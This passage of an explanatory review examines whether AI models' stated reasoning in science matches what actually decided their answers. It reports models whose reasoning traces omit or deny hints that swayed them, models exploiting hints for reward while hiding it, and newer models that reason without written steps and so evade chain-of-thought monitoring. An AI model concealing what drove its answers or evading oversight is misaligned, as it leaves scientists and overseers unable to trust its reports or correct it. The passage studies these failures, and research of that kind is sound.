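# Are AI models' explanations in science faithful, or only persuasive?

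## What makes a model's explanation faithful?

Many AI models used in science now supply an explanation with their answer, meaning an account of why they produced it. The explanation might be a page of chemical reasoning before a proposed molecule, or a drawing of a drug candidate with the supposedly decisive atoms in red. It is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its output. People easily confuse faithfulness with truth or persuasiveness, but an explanation can be true or convincing without being faithful.

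A model can give a correct answer after writing incorrect reasoning. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of molecules to Chem-R, a language model specialised for chemistry, and asked for the structures. In one example, Chem-R returned the right molecule, but the reasoning it wrote beforehand mentioned nitrogen, which the molecule doesn't contain. Anyone scoring only the answer would have missed the error.

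The reasoning is false, which software can establish instantly by comparing the named atoms with the molecule's structure. It would probably still convince a reader who does not check the atoms. Whether it is faithful is harder to determine, because checking the structure doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Something to do with nitrogen may have played a part in the computation and then dropped out, or the sentence may have had no effect on anything. Finding out requires experiments on the model. When Li and colleagues altered statements of this kind, most answers stayed the same.

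### Faithful, true and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the definitions that much later work has adopted. An explanation's faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and its plausibility is how convincing it is to humans. Its truth about the world is a third property, which neither definition covers. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in biomedicine between explaining a model and explaining the phenomena behind its data.

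A narrower term, "grounded", describes a single claim that matches the molecule, sequence or data it is about. *MolLean* (2026) presents a language for chemical reasoning that a program can verify. In one small example, the task is to propose a molecule with one amine group (a nitrogen-based group). The model proposes methylamine and states that it has one amine group, and a structural check confirms this. An explanation can still be false when the claims in it are grounded. For example, a toxic molecule may contain an amine, but the amine may not be why it is toxic. Li and colleagues use "faithful" differently, for reasoning text that contains no invented chemical groups. Such text is grounded, but the model may not have used it to reach its answer.

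An explanation can have any combination of faithfulness, truth and plausibility. Some of the clearest examples come from simple arithmetic, where researchers have traced part of a model's computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's language model, Claude, adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the sum, another computes its exact last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible and describes a correct way to add, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't describe the two paths. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full analysis, which was done on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the results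 are stronger evidence that these paths exist than that no others do.

Anthropic also found a case where all three properties hold. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched an internal step that computed the square root of 64. On another problem, which required the cosine of a large number, Claude described a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of it inside the model. If the answer is also wrong, such an explanation has only one of the three properties, plausibility.

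An explanation can also be faithful and true and still sound absurd. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating that helix, much as one turns the hand of a clock. A model that explained a sum this way might be describing its own computation accurately, but most readers would think the explanation was nonsense. A model that had merely memorised the sum could give the same explanation, which would then be unfaithful even though the mathematics was sound.

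An explanation can be faithful to a model but false about the world. The standard example, which Rizzo and colleagues recall, is an image classifier that learned to detect huskies by the snow around them. "This is a husky because there is snow" would be faithful to the classifier but wrong about dogs, and few people would find it convincing. An error that experts share would be more dangerous. Suppose a toxicity model treats every nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens) as a sign of poison, and its explanation states that rule. The explanation would be faithful, and many chemists might accept it, even though some ordinary medicines contain a nitro group.

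Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind a model's decision. Instead, it highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighted punctuation is not faithful, true or plausible, yet people would make better decisions with this system than without it, because they would be more inclined to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible. Good results for users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and neither are people's ratings of an explanation, which measure only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that people who could judge faithfulness by reading an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

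Their main warning is about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. The explanation has legal consequences, and a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because an odd explanation would at least give the judge a reason to look again. Li and colleagues see a similar risk for a chemist who takes an invented group as evidence for a proposed molecule, though they did not test whether chemists do this.

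Every explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. A yes-or-no standard would therefore fail every method, so Jacovi and Goldberg call for judging faithfulness by degree. An explanation method might be faithful enough for one model and task, or for one range of inputs, and useless elsewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a faithful explanation to describe a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified version that preserves what caused what. Roughly, every reason the explanation gives must have influenced the answer, and no decisive reason may be missing. Even this standard does not require a model to write out every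 internal operation. That leniency seems right for scientific use, because a chemist doesn't need the individual multiplications but does need to know whether the text includes the decisive consideration.

A harder problem is that a network's "reasoning process" has no standard definition. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on unstated assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. The addition example shows that this assumption can fail, since carrying the 1 and Claude's parallel paths both give 95.

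### What the models produce, and three forms of explanation

A language model takes in text, divided into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Repeating this step produces a whole answer and any reasoning that accompanies it. Chemists can also enter a molecule as text using SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of characters (methylamine is CN).

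A protein language model takes a protein's sequence as input, with one letter for each amino acid, or residue. For each position, it outputs probabilities for the amino acids that could occur there and a list of numbers that other programs use to predict the protein's structure or function. It doesn't write prose, but some newer systems, called biological reasoning models, are language models that answer questions in words from protein, DNA or cell data.

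A molecular property predictor takes a molecule, often as a graph of atoms and bonds, and outputs a number or category, such as its solubility or whether it is likely to be toxic. Any explanation of the prediction has to come from an additional method.

These differences limit which explanations are available. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes three forms of explanation, each of which must be accurate about something different.

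A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. The model takes an input x, draws a trace r from p(r | x), and then draws an answer y from p(y | x, r). Because the model still has x when it draws y, it may get the answer directly from x, with r having little effect. A trace is faithful only if its steps contributed to the answer in the way the text describes, and the text doesn't leave out anything that determined the answer.

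For a post-hoc rationale, the model first draws an answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then draws an explanation z from p(z | x, y). The explanation therefore cannot have influenced the answer. To be faithful, it must correctly describe the computation that produced the answer. But because it is generated with the answer already given, it can argue for any answer, including a wrong one. If a second model writes the rationale, it has access only to the first model's input and output, unless someone supplies information about the first model's internal state. In a common test described by Sun, researchers insert a word into the input. If the prediction changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

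An attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word, atom, residue or gene, a score (a₁ to aₙ) for its influence on the output. It is faithful if the high scores fall on the parts that the prediction depended on. Researchers check this by deleting the high-scoring parts, which should weaken the prediction, or by keeping only those parts, which should preserve it. Because each part gets a single score, an attribution can miss an effect that two chemical groups have only together. Attributions also leave much of the explaining to the reader. Rizzo and colleagues describe an explanation as evidence from the model combined with a human interpretation of it. If a chemist sees a red patch on a hydroxyl group (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen) and thinks "hydrogen bond", the patch is the evidence and the hydrogen bond is the interpretation, which can be wrong even when the scores are right.

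Written explanations give reasons in words, but Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that when a text generator learns from explanations written by people, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. The training rewards text that resembles what a person would write about the question. A person would describe their own method or a textbook's, and the training never compares the text with the model's computation. Anthropic suggests this may explain Claude's account of addition, because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people but had to develop its own way of doing them.

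Rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that its explanations are faithful. Li and colleagues point out that the expected reward has no term for the reasoning trace, so two models with the same distribution of answers earn the same reward even if one of them makes up its traces. A written explanation may still be faithful in a particular case, as with the square root of 0.64.

### When the rules were the explanation

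Early scientific AI had much less of this problem. DENDRAL, a project begun in 1965, worked out the structures of organic molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass, and the chemist has to infer the original structure from the peaks. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes a method in three stages. A planner applied rules of the form "this set of peaks implies this substructure". A generator then listed every structure compatible with the planner's constraints exactly once. A tester used rules about how molecules break to predict a spectrum for each candidate, and ranked the candidates by how well their spectra matched the real one. Labels in the output showed which rule had produced each predicted peak.

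In one session with a program that generates molecular structures, a chemist enters the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and a list of constraints. Among other things, the molecule must contain a five-membered ring with a keto group (a carbon doubly bonded to an oxygen) and must have no methyl groups. The program returns 47 structures. It discards a candidate only for violating a listed constraint, so the list explains why any other structure with that formula is missing. If the chemist removes the ban on methyl groups, the program also returns every structure that violated only that constraint.

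The rules DENDRAL used to reach its conclusions were thus also its explanation, so the explanation was faithful even where the rules were wrong. Its first theory of fragmentation assumed that every bond that could break would break, one at a time. This was nearly right for amino acids but inadequate for other classes of compound. The program was not fully transparent, either. Lindsay and colleagues admit that knowledge as basic as the valence of carbon was spread over so many subprograms that nobody could easily have isolated it. DENDRAL also offered no interactive explanations, though its designers expected it to keep a record of its reasoning steps.

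*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts DENDRAL with today's research agents built on language models, whose reasoning largely can't be inspected. A neural network computes with millions or billions of learned numbers and has no list of rules that a chemist could read or edit. Its explanation is a further output, or the product of a separate method, so it may not match the computation. We therefore need evidence on whether the explanation matches the computation, and on whether the scientists who read it believe it whether or not it does.

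## How often does a language model's stated reasoning omit what decided its answer?

Researchers can rarely trace a language model's computation as Anthropic did with Claude's sums. Instead, they usually change something in the question or in the model's stated reasoning, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasoning accounts for the change. When a planted hint decides the answer, the stated reasoning omits the hint between about a tenth and three quarters of the time, depending on the model, the hint and who judges the text. How much this matters depends partly on whether the model needed to write down its reasoning to reach the answer.

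### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features to a prompt that pushed the model towards a particular answer, for example by attributing that answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and never mentioned the added features. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes some later reasoning models that even wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint.

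Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a standard measurement in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results and repeats the test on other models. The multiple-choice questions come from MMLU, an exam spanning 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

In Young's version, the model first answers a question without a hint, giving an answer a₀. Young then picks a wrong option t at random, adds a hint that points to t, and asks again, giving a₁. The hint counts as influential only if a₁ = t and a₁ ≠ a₀, meaning that the model switched to the hinted option. For those cases alone, a second language model reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint. The result is a fraction:

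acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, did so in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what decided its answer.

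They also tested whether more outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers regardless of how it reached them, would fix the problem. This training might lead a model to rely more on its trace, and so to report more of what mattered. According to Young, it did raise acknowledgement, but the gains were modest and levelled off. When the training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

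Young tested 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models on 498 questions. Text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

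The measured rate of omission varied greatly with the kind of hint and the method of judging. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
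| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why the choice of judge matters. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half of them presented the professor's view as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model notes the professor's opinion in its trace, says it will work the problem out independently, and then reaches the professor's option by a strained argument. A phrase search would count that trace as acknowledging the hint, even though it would mislead a reader about why the model chose that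 option.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues reported for a model of the same name. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Such rates depend on the hint and the judge as well as the model, so it makes little sense to quote one as a property of the model alone. The figures may also be slightly too low, because any change to a prompt can make an uncertain model switch answers, and sometimes it will switch to the hinted option by chance. The test would wrongly count that switch as a concealed influence of the hint.

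Young describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A scientist who mentions a favoured hypothesis in a prompt is giving the model something close to a hint. If the hypothesis is right, this result suggests that the model's stated reasoning may present it as the model's own conclusion.

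Many reasoning models produce a trace and then a shorter final response. Using a rough keyword count, Young also found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint in some way, but only about 28.6% of final responses did. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though final responses may also omit the hint because they omit most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final response is much less likely to learn about the hint.

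### Damaging the trace

Besides using hint tests to find causes that the text omits, researchers can check whether the causes it states had any effect. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, let a model write a trace, then altered it before the model answered. They cut the trace short, reworded it, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the written steps lead to the answer, cutting or corrupting them should often change the answer.

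The outcome varied widely by task. On some tasks the answer followed the damaged text, and on others the model gave its original answer regardless. Lanham and colleagues also paraphrased part of the trace to test whether its exact phrasing carried information that a human reader could not see, since paraphrasing would destroy that information. On most tasks, the model reached its original answer more often as they paraphrased more of the trace, which suggests that any hidden content contributed little.

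The most drastic cut removes the whole trace. Lanham and colleagues argued that if the model gives the same answer with and without it, the reasoning is probably post hoc and there is no strong reason to think it faithful. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, which would mean the most capable models explain themselves least faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions that conclusion. The trend came from a single family of models, and the measure may be tracking ability instead of faithfulness. A strong model gets an easy question right with or without a trace, so its answer stays the same regardless of whether it used the trace when it had one.

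Research on the internals of language models is a reason to take that objection seriously. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes a study in which a model worked toward an answer directly from the question while also following its written steps. The two routes converged in the model's later layers. When both routes lead to the same answer, removing the written steps can leave the answer unchanged even if the model had been using them. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model could do without the written steps, but not that they had no influence.

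A changed answer is ambiguous too. A model that fails when its trace is cut short may have lost a reason it was relying on, or it may only have lost computation, because each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers before it has to answer. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which models solved complex problems after producing only rows of dots. Replacing a true step with a false one of similar length keeps the amount of text the same, so it gives better evidence than cutting the trace.

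### Asking the question both ways

Planted hints and corrupted traces are artificial, and models may behave differently when nobody is trying to mislead them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used neither in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models "Is X larger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y larger than X?" Exactly one of the answers should be yes. If a model regularly answers no to both and gives a convincing argument each time, something other than those arguments is deciding its answers.

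When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. The same facts imply that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model again answered no, reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 99% of 200 attempts and to the second in 63%. Neither trace would look suspicious to someone who saw it alone and didn't check a map.

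Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs, on subjects such as film release dates and book lengths, and collected ten responses to each question. They called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And the model had to do worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions exclude most random errors and leave cases where a general preference for yes or no seems to have overridden the facts.

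The rates were low and varied by model. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed a short reasoning trace, was unfaithful on two of 4,834 pairs, or 0.04%. Allowing it a much longer trace did not help. It sometimes invented grounds for answering yes or no to questions that it had declined to answer, for lack of information, when limited to the short trace.

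Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus looks almost perfect on the reversed-question test but poor on the hint test, where Chen and colleagues found that it left out three quarters of the hints that had swayed it. These results are compatible because the tests count different things. The hint test counts only answers that a known influence has changed, whereas the reversed-question test counts every pair of questions, including the great majority where the model knows the facts and no bias affects its answers. The hint test therefore estimates how often a reasoning trace reveals an influence when there is one, while the reversed-question test estimates how often one particular influence, a leaning towards yes or no, decides the answers in ordinary use.

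Changing the order of the words might change which facts the model recalls, which could explain some of the contradictions even if each trace is faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out, but they report two findings against it. The bias was partly detectable in the model's internal state before it began to write, and models often kept the facts the same in one version and altered them in the other, for instance by giving a film two different release dates.

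They found a related fault in models' answers to difficult mathematics problems. A model would reach a correct conclusion through an illogical step and present the result as a proof. When they showed the model the same step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as illogical.

### A trace can be useful without being complete

Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that about a quarter explicitly treated it as a way of interpreting the model. The hint tests make that hard to defend as a general practice. Pan and colleagues think the problem comes from the basic design of these models. A network computes along many routes at once, while a trace is a single sequence of text, so it can report at most a fraction of what happened.

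A partial report can still be very useful. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought may remain highly informative for someone watching for misbehaviour, even if it does not mirror the internal computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading a reasoning model's chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and final outputs.

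Researchers call this property monitorability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on what an overseer can work out from the trace and other evidence, whereas faithfulness depends on how well the trace matches the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the computation to the trace to the monitor, with separate limits at each link.

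Either property can exist without the other. An agent might delete inconvenient data points and write, "These outliers will spoil the fit, so I'll drop them." If a bias it never mentions also affected which points it dropped, the trace is incomplete but still gives a supervisor enough warning. A trace might also reflect the computation accurately in a form that nobody can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores traces for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning needed to reach the output). It treats faithfulness as a separate property, which its scores do not measure.

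An incomplete trace may be enough for a scientist supervising an automated laboratory, who mostly wants to know whether the system is about to do something wrong. But a scientist who wants to learn why a model predicts that a compound is toxic needs the trace to include the reason that decided the prediction, and the monitoring results don't show that it does.

### Reasoning that a model needs

There is more reason to trust a trace when the model needs it to reach the answer. A hint such as "the professor thinks it's C" takes no reasoning to use, so the model can use it without writing about it. Most of Young's questions come from MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, and Pan and colleagues report that a chain of thought often brings negligible improvement on such tasks. The large gains come in mathematics and symbolic logic. The hint tests therefore largely examine traces on tasks where models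 need them least, and their results may be too pessimistic about harder work.

Theory partly supports this. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, L. If it answers without writing any steps, L limits how many operations it can perform one after another. If it writes k tokens first, each new token can build on the ones before, and the limit grows to roughly k × L. Some problems, such as deciding whether any route connects two points in a network, need more consecutive steps as the input gets larger. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve such a problem at every size in one pass. To solve the large cases, it has to store intermediate results in what it writes.

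*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found reasoning traces that left out key influences on the answer, even on tasks the model could not do without writing out its reasoning. The size of the problem is uncertain because the paper studied only harmless behaviours, and deciding what counts as a key influence took some judgement. But the finding shows that a trace can be incomplete even when the model depends on it. A model could write out a long calculation because it has to, and still never mention why it chose that calculation.

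Models also need written reasoning for fewer problems than before. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

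Astra may still use its trace when it writes one, just as a person who can do a sum in their head may still use paper. But nobody can now assume that a 20-minute problem forced the model to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's own evaluations also found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

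OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the change to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The standard measure of success there is perplexity. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence for the same relationship. Lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, so developers can't easily get the improvement without this side effect.

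Some changes in architecture have a similar effect. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers several times. That would relax the limit set by L, because the model could perform more consecutive steps before it has to write anything down.

OpenAI found that two kinds of later training, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that rewarding final answers for looking good to a reader may indirectly push the trace in the same direction, because largely the same weights produce both. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies, and neither measure shows how often a trace omits something in normal use. Still, OpenAI's results give no reason to expect omissions to disappear as models improve.

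### An omission does not make the rest false

Suppose a model is asked which of four liquids boils at the highest temperature, and it picks B. When told that a professor favours C, it picks C and writes a paragraph about hydrogen bonding without mentioning the professor. The hint test has shown that the professor's opinion made the difference and that the trace left it out, but not that the model ignored hydrogen bonding. The test would count the same failure whether the model found B and C almost equally likely on chemical grounds and the opinion decided between them, or it settled on C at once and then wrote a chemical justification.

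A hint can also work through the written reasoning. It might lead the model to recall facts that favour C, and those facts, once written down, might determine the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Such a trace still fails the strict standard of Barez and colleagues, because it omits a decisive reason. By a graded standard, it is an accurate account of the later part of the process that leaves out how the process began. It would help someone check the chemistry but not find out why the model changed its mind.

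Passing these tests is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* acknowledges that a model could get a perfect score by listing every feature of the question as an influence. Arcuschin and colleagues say that consistent answers to reversed questions are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. More generally, Parcalabescu and Frank point out that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and do not observe its inner workings, a point repeated in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). To find out whether the hydrogen bonding affected the answer, an experimenter would have to change it, either in the trace or in the molecule.

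## Do chemistry models use the reasoning they write?

Experimenters can check a chemistry model's stated reason against the molecule it describes, then alter the reason and see whether the answer changes. The most detailed experiments of this kind, on small open models, suggest that answers depend very little on the chemical groups a model names in its prose, and more on the fragments of molecular structure it writes while reasoning.

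Software such as RDKit can easily check whether a molecule contains a carboxylic acid group, so no expert or second language model has to judge the wording. It turns a SMILES string into a graph of atoms and bonds, then searches the graph for the pattern that defines the group, a carbon with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to an OH.

Even a short reasoning trace can describe a different molecule from the one the model gives as its answer. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) includes an example from Mistral's model Magistral Small to illustrate how transparent its reasoning is. The task was to make a molecule more soluble. The model described a naphthalene core with a carboxylic acid and two methoxy groups, and recommended replacing one methoxy group with a piperazine ring. The SMILES string it then gave contains the naphthalene and the piperazine,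 but it has no carboxylic acid, no methoxy group, and an amide that the reasoning doesn't mention.

### Counting invented groups

Li and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether0 are specialised for chemistry, and the fourth is a general reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Each model gave 16,107 responses across twelve kinds of task. Of these, 3,300 were molecules produced from written captions, 3,300 were captions for molecules, and 5,007 were answers to retrosynthesis problems, which ask for starting materials that could react to form a target molecule. The other nine tasks involved generating, editing or optimising molecules.

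A rule-based program uses a library of names and synonyms to find the chemical groups and ring systems that each trace mentions. On caption-to-molecule questions, it ignores groups that belong only to a precursor, since a target derived from an alcohol, for example, needn't contain an alcohol group itself. It counts any remaining group as fabricated if the group doesn't appear in the caption, the molecule the model proposed or the correct molecule.

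Suppose a trace makes m claims, and g(cᵢ) is 1 if claim cᵢ has support and 0 if it has none. The unsupported share u and the fabrication score ER are

u = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ g(cᵢ)

ER = min(100, κu)

where κ is 75 for caption-to-molecule and 60 for the other tasks. A caption-to-molecule trace that names four groups, one of them invented, has u = 0.25 and a score of 18.75. This scaling makes the score hard to interpret, so the plain share of fabricated claims is more informative. Even in the best of the four models it was about 14%, or one claim in seven.

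One author, a chemist, judged 257 of the extracted claims without seeing the program's verdicts and found that it had read 249 correctly. Nobody estimated how many claims the program missed. It also cannot score reasons outside its vocabulary, such as an argument about a reaction mechanism, so the figures cover only explicit structural claims.

### False chemistry beside correct answers

On caption-to-molecule questions, 35% of Chem-R's traces contained at least one fabricated group. Traces with correct answers were only slightly less likely to contain one than the others. The table gives shares of all 3,300 responses, and its bottom row is calculated from the published totals.

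| Chem-R's answer | No fabricated group | At least one fabricated group |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% |

About 31% of the exactly correct answers came with invented chemistry, compared with roughly 37% of the wrong ones. Fabrication scores averaged 6.4 for the correct answers and 6.8 for the wrong ones, and the correlation between score and correctness was smaller than 0.02. The correlation was also close to zero for retrosynthesis and caption writing.

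A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the chemistry written beside it is sound. But the near-zero correlation doesn't show that false claims are harmless, because a false claim can pass the program's check more easily when the answer is wrong. The program accepts a group that appears in either the proposed molecule or the correct one, and these differ only when the answer is wrong. If a model writes that the target has a nitro group and then wrongly proposes a compound with one, the claim passes even though the target has no nitro group. Checking claims against the correct molecule alone might reveal a stronger link between false claims and wrong answers.

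Reasoning can also pass every check and still end in a wrong answer. In *MolLean*, the model writes its reasoning as operations and claims, which a program checks, and it can revise a rejected trace up to eight times. On the same set of 3,300 captions, 79.0% of the final traces from the language model Qwen3.6-27B passed, but only 33.1% of its answers were correct. In one case, the model first proposed the right salt, but the program rejected it because the structure was in two disconnected parts. The model then removed the chloride and the claim that the molecule should contain it, and the revised trace passed.

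Models probably invent chemistry more often for unfamiliar compounds. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compares models' claims with chemical databases. The rate of wrong molecular formulas rose from 0% for well-known compounds to 58% for recent ones, and recent drugs such as sotorasib were among the worst cases. Recalling a drug's formula differs from describing a structure given in the question, but the pattern is still a concern for drug discovery, where the molecules studied are usually new.

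### Altering the trace and altering the question

These results concern whether the stated chemistry is true. To test whether the models use it, Li and colleagues took traces that correctly named a group in the target molecule, replaced the name with that of a random wrong group, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. For Chem-R, this lowered the average log-probability per answer token by 0.0007, while the same replacement in the caption lowered it by 0.20. For a 30-token answer, the change to the trace would reduce the probability of the whole answer to about 98% of its original value, and the change to the caption would reduce it to about 1/400.

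In a second test, they altered every group name in the trace and had the model write a new answer. The table shows how often Chem-R's correct answers became wrong after this and other changes. Only rows with the same set of answers are directly comparable.

| What the researchers changed | Answers that became wrong | Set of originally correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group names in the trace, replaced by synonyms | 2.3% | 4,936, from three tasks |
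| Group names in the trace, replaced by wrong groups | 7% | 4,950, from the same tasks |
| The whole trace, replaced by another molecule's | about 30% | 4,950, from the same tasks |
| Group names in the trace, replaced by wrong groups | 5.1% | 669 tested both ways |
| The group named in the question, replaced by a wrong one | 41.3% | the same 669 |
| Group names in the trace, replaced by wrong groups | 5.7% | those with a drafted SMILES |
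| The drafted SMILES, replaced by a wrong structure | 11.4% | those with a drafted SMILES |

The fairest comparison is among the 669 answers with both results, where wrong groups in the trace spoiled 34 answers and wrong groups in the question spoiled 276. Across all the models and tasks tested this way, wrong groups spoiled 1–11% of answers when they were in the trace and 16–78% when they were in the question. Harmless rewording in the synonym test also spoiled a few answers, so false chemistry accounts for only part of the small effect of altering the trace.

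The effect might be small because the model's prose only repeats the caption, which would let the model recover the right group from the caption even if it normally relied on its own text. Li and colleagues therefore separated the groups copied from the caption from those the model had worked out for itself. Altering either kind barely changed the probability of the correct answer. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a caption can imply a group without naming it. For example, a caption that calls a compound an amino acid implies a carboxylic acid.

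The test also makes the trace conflict with the question, which is the more reliable source for what the molecule should be. A model is therefore behaving sensibly when it ignores a false statement in its trace that the question contradicts. Because the researchers inserted errors only where the model had answered correctly, they learned that a false group rarely ruins a right answer, but not whether the groups a model invents contribute to its wrong answers.

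### Drafted structures as working notes

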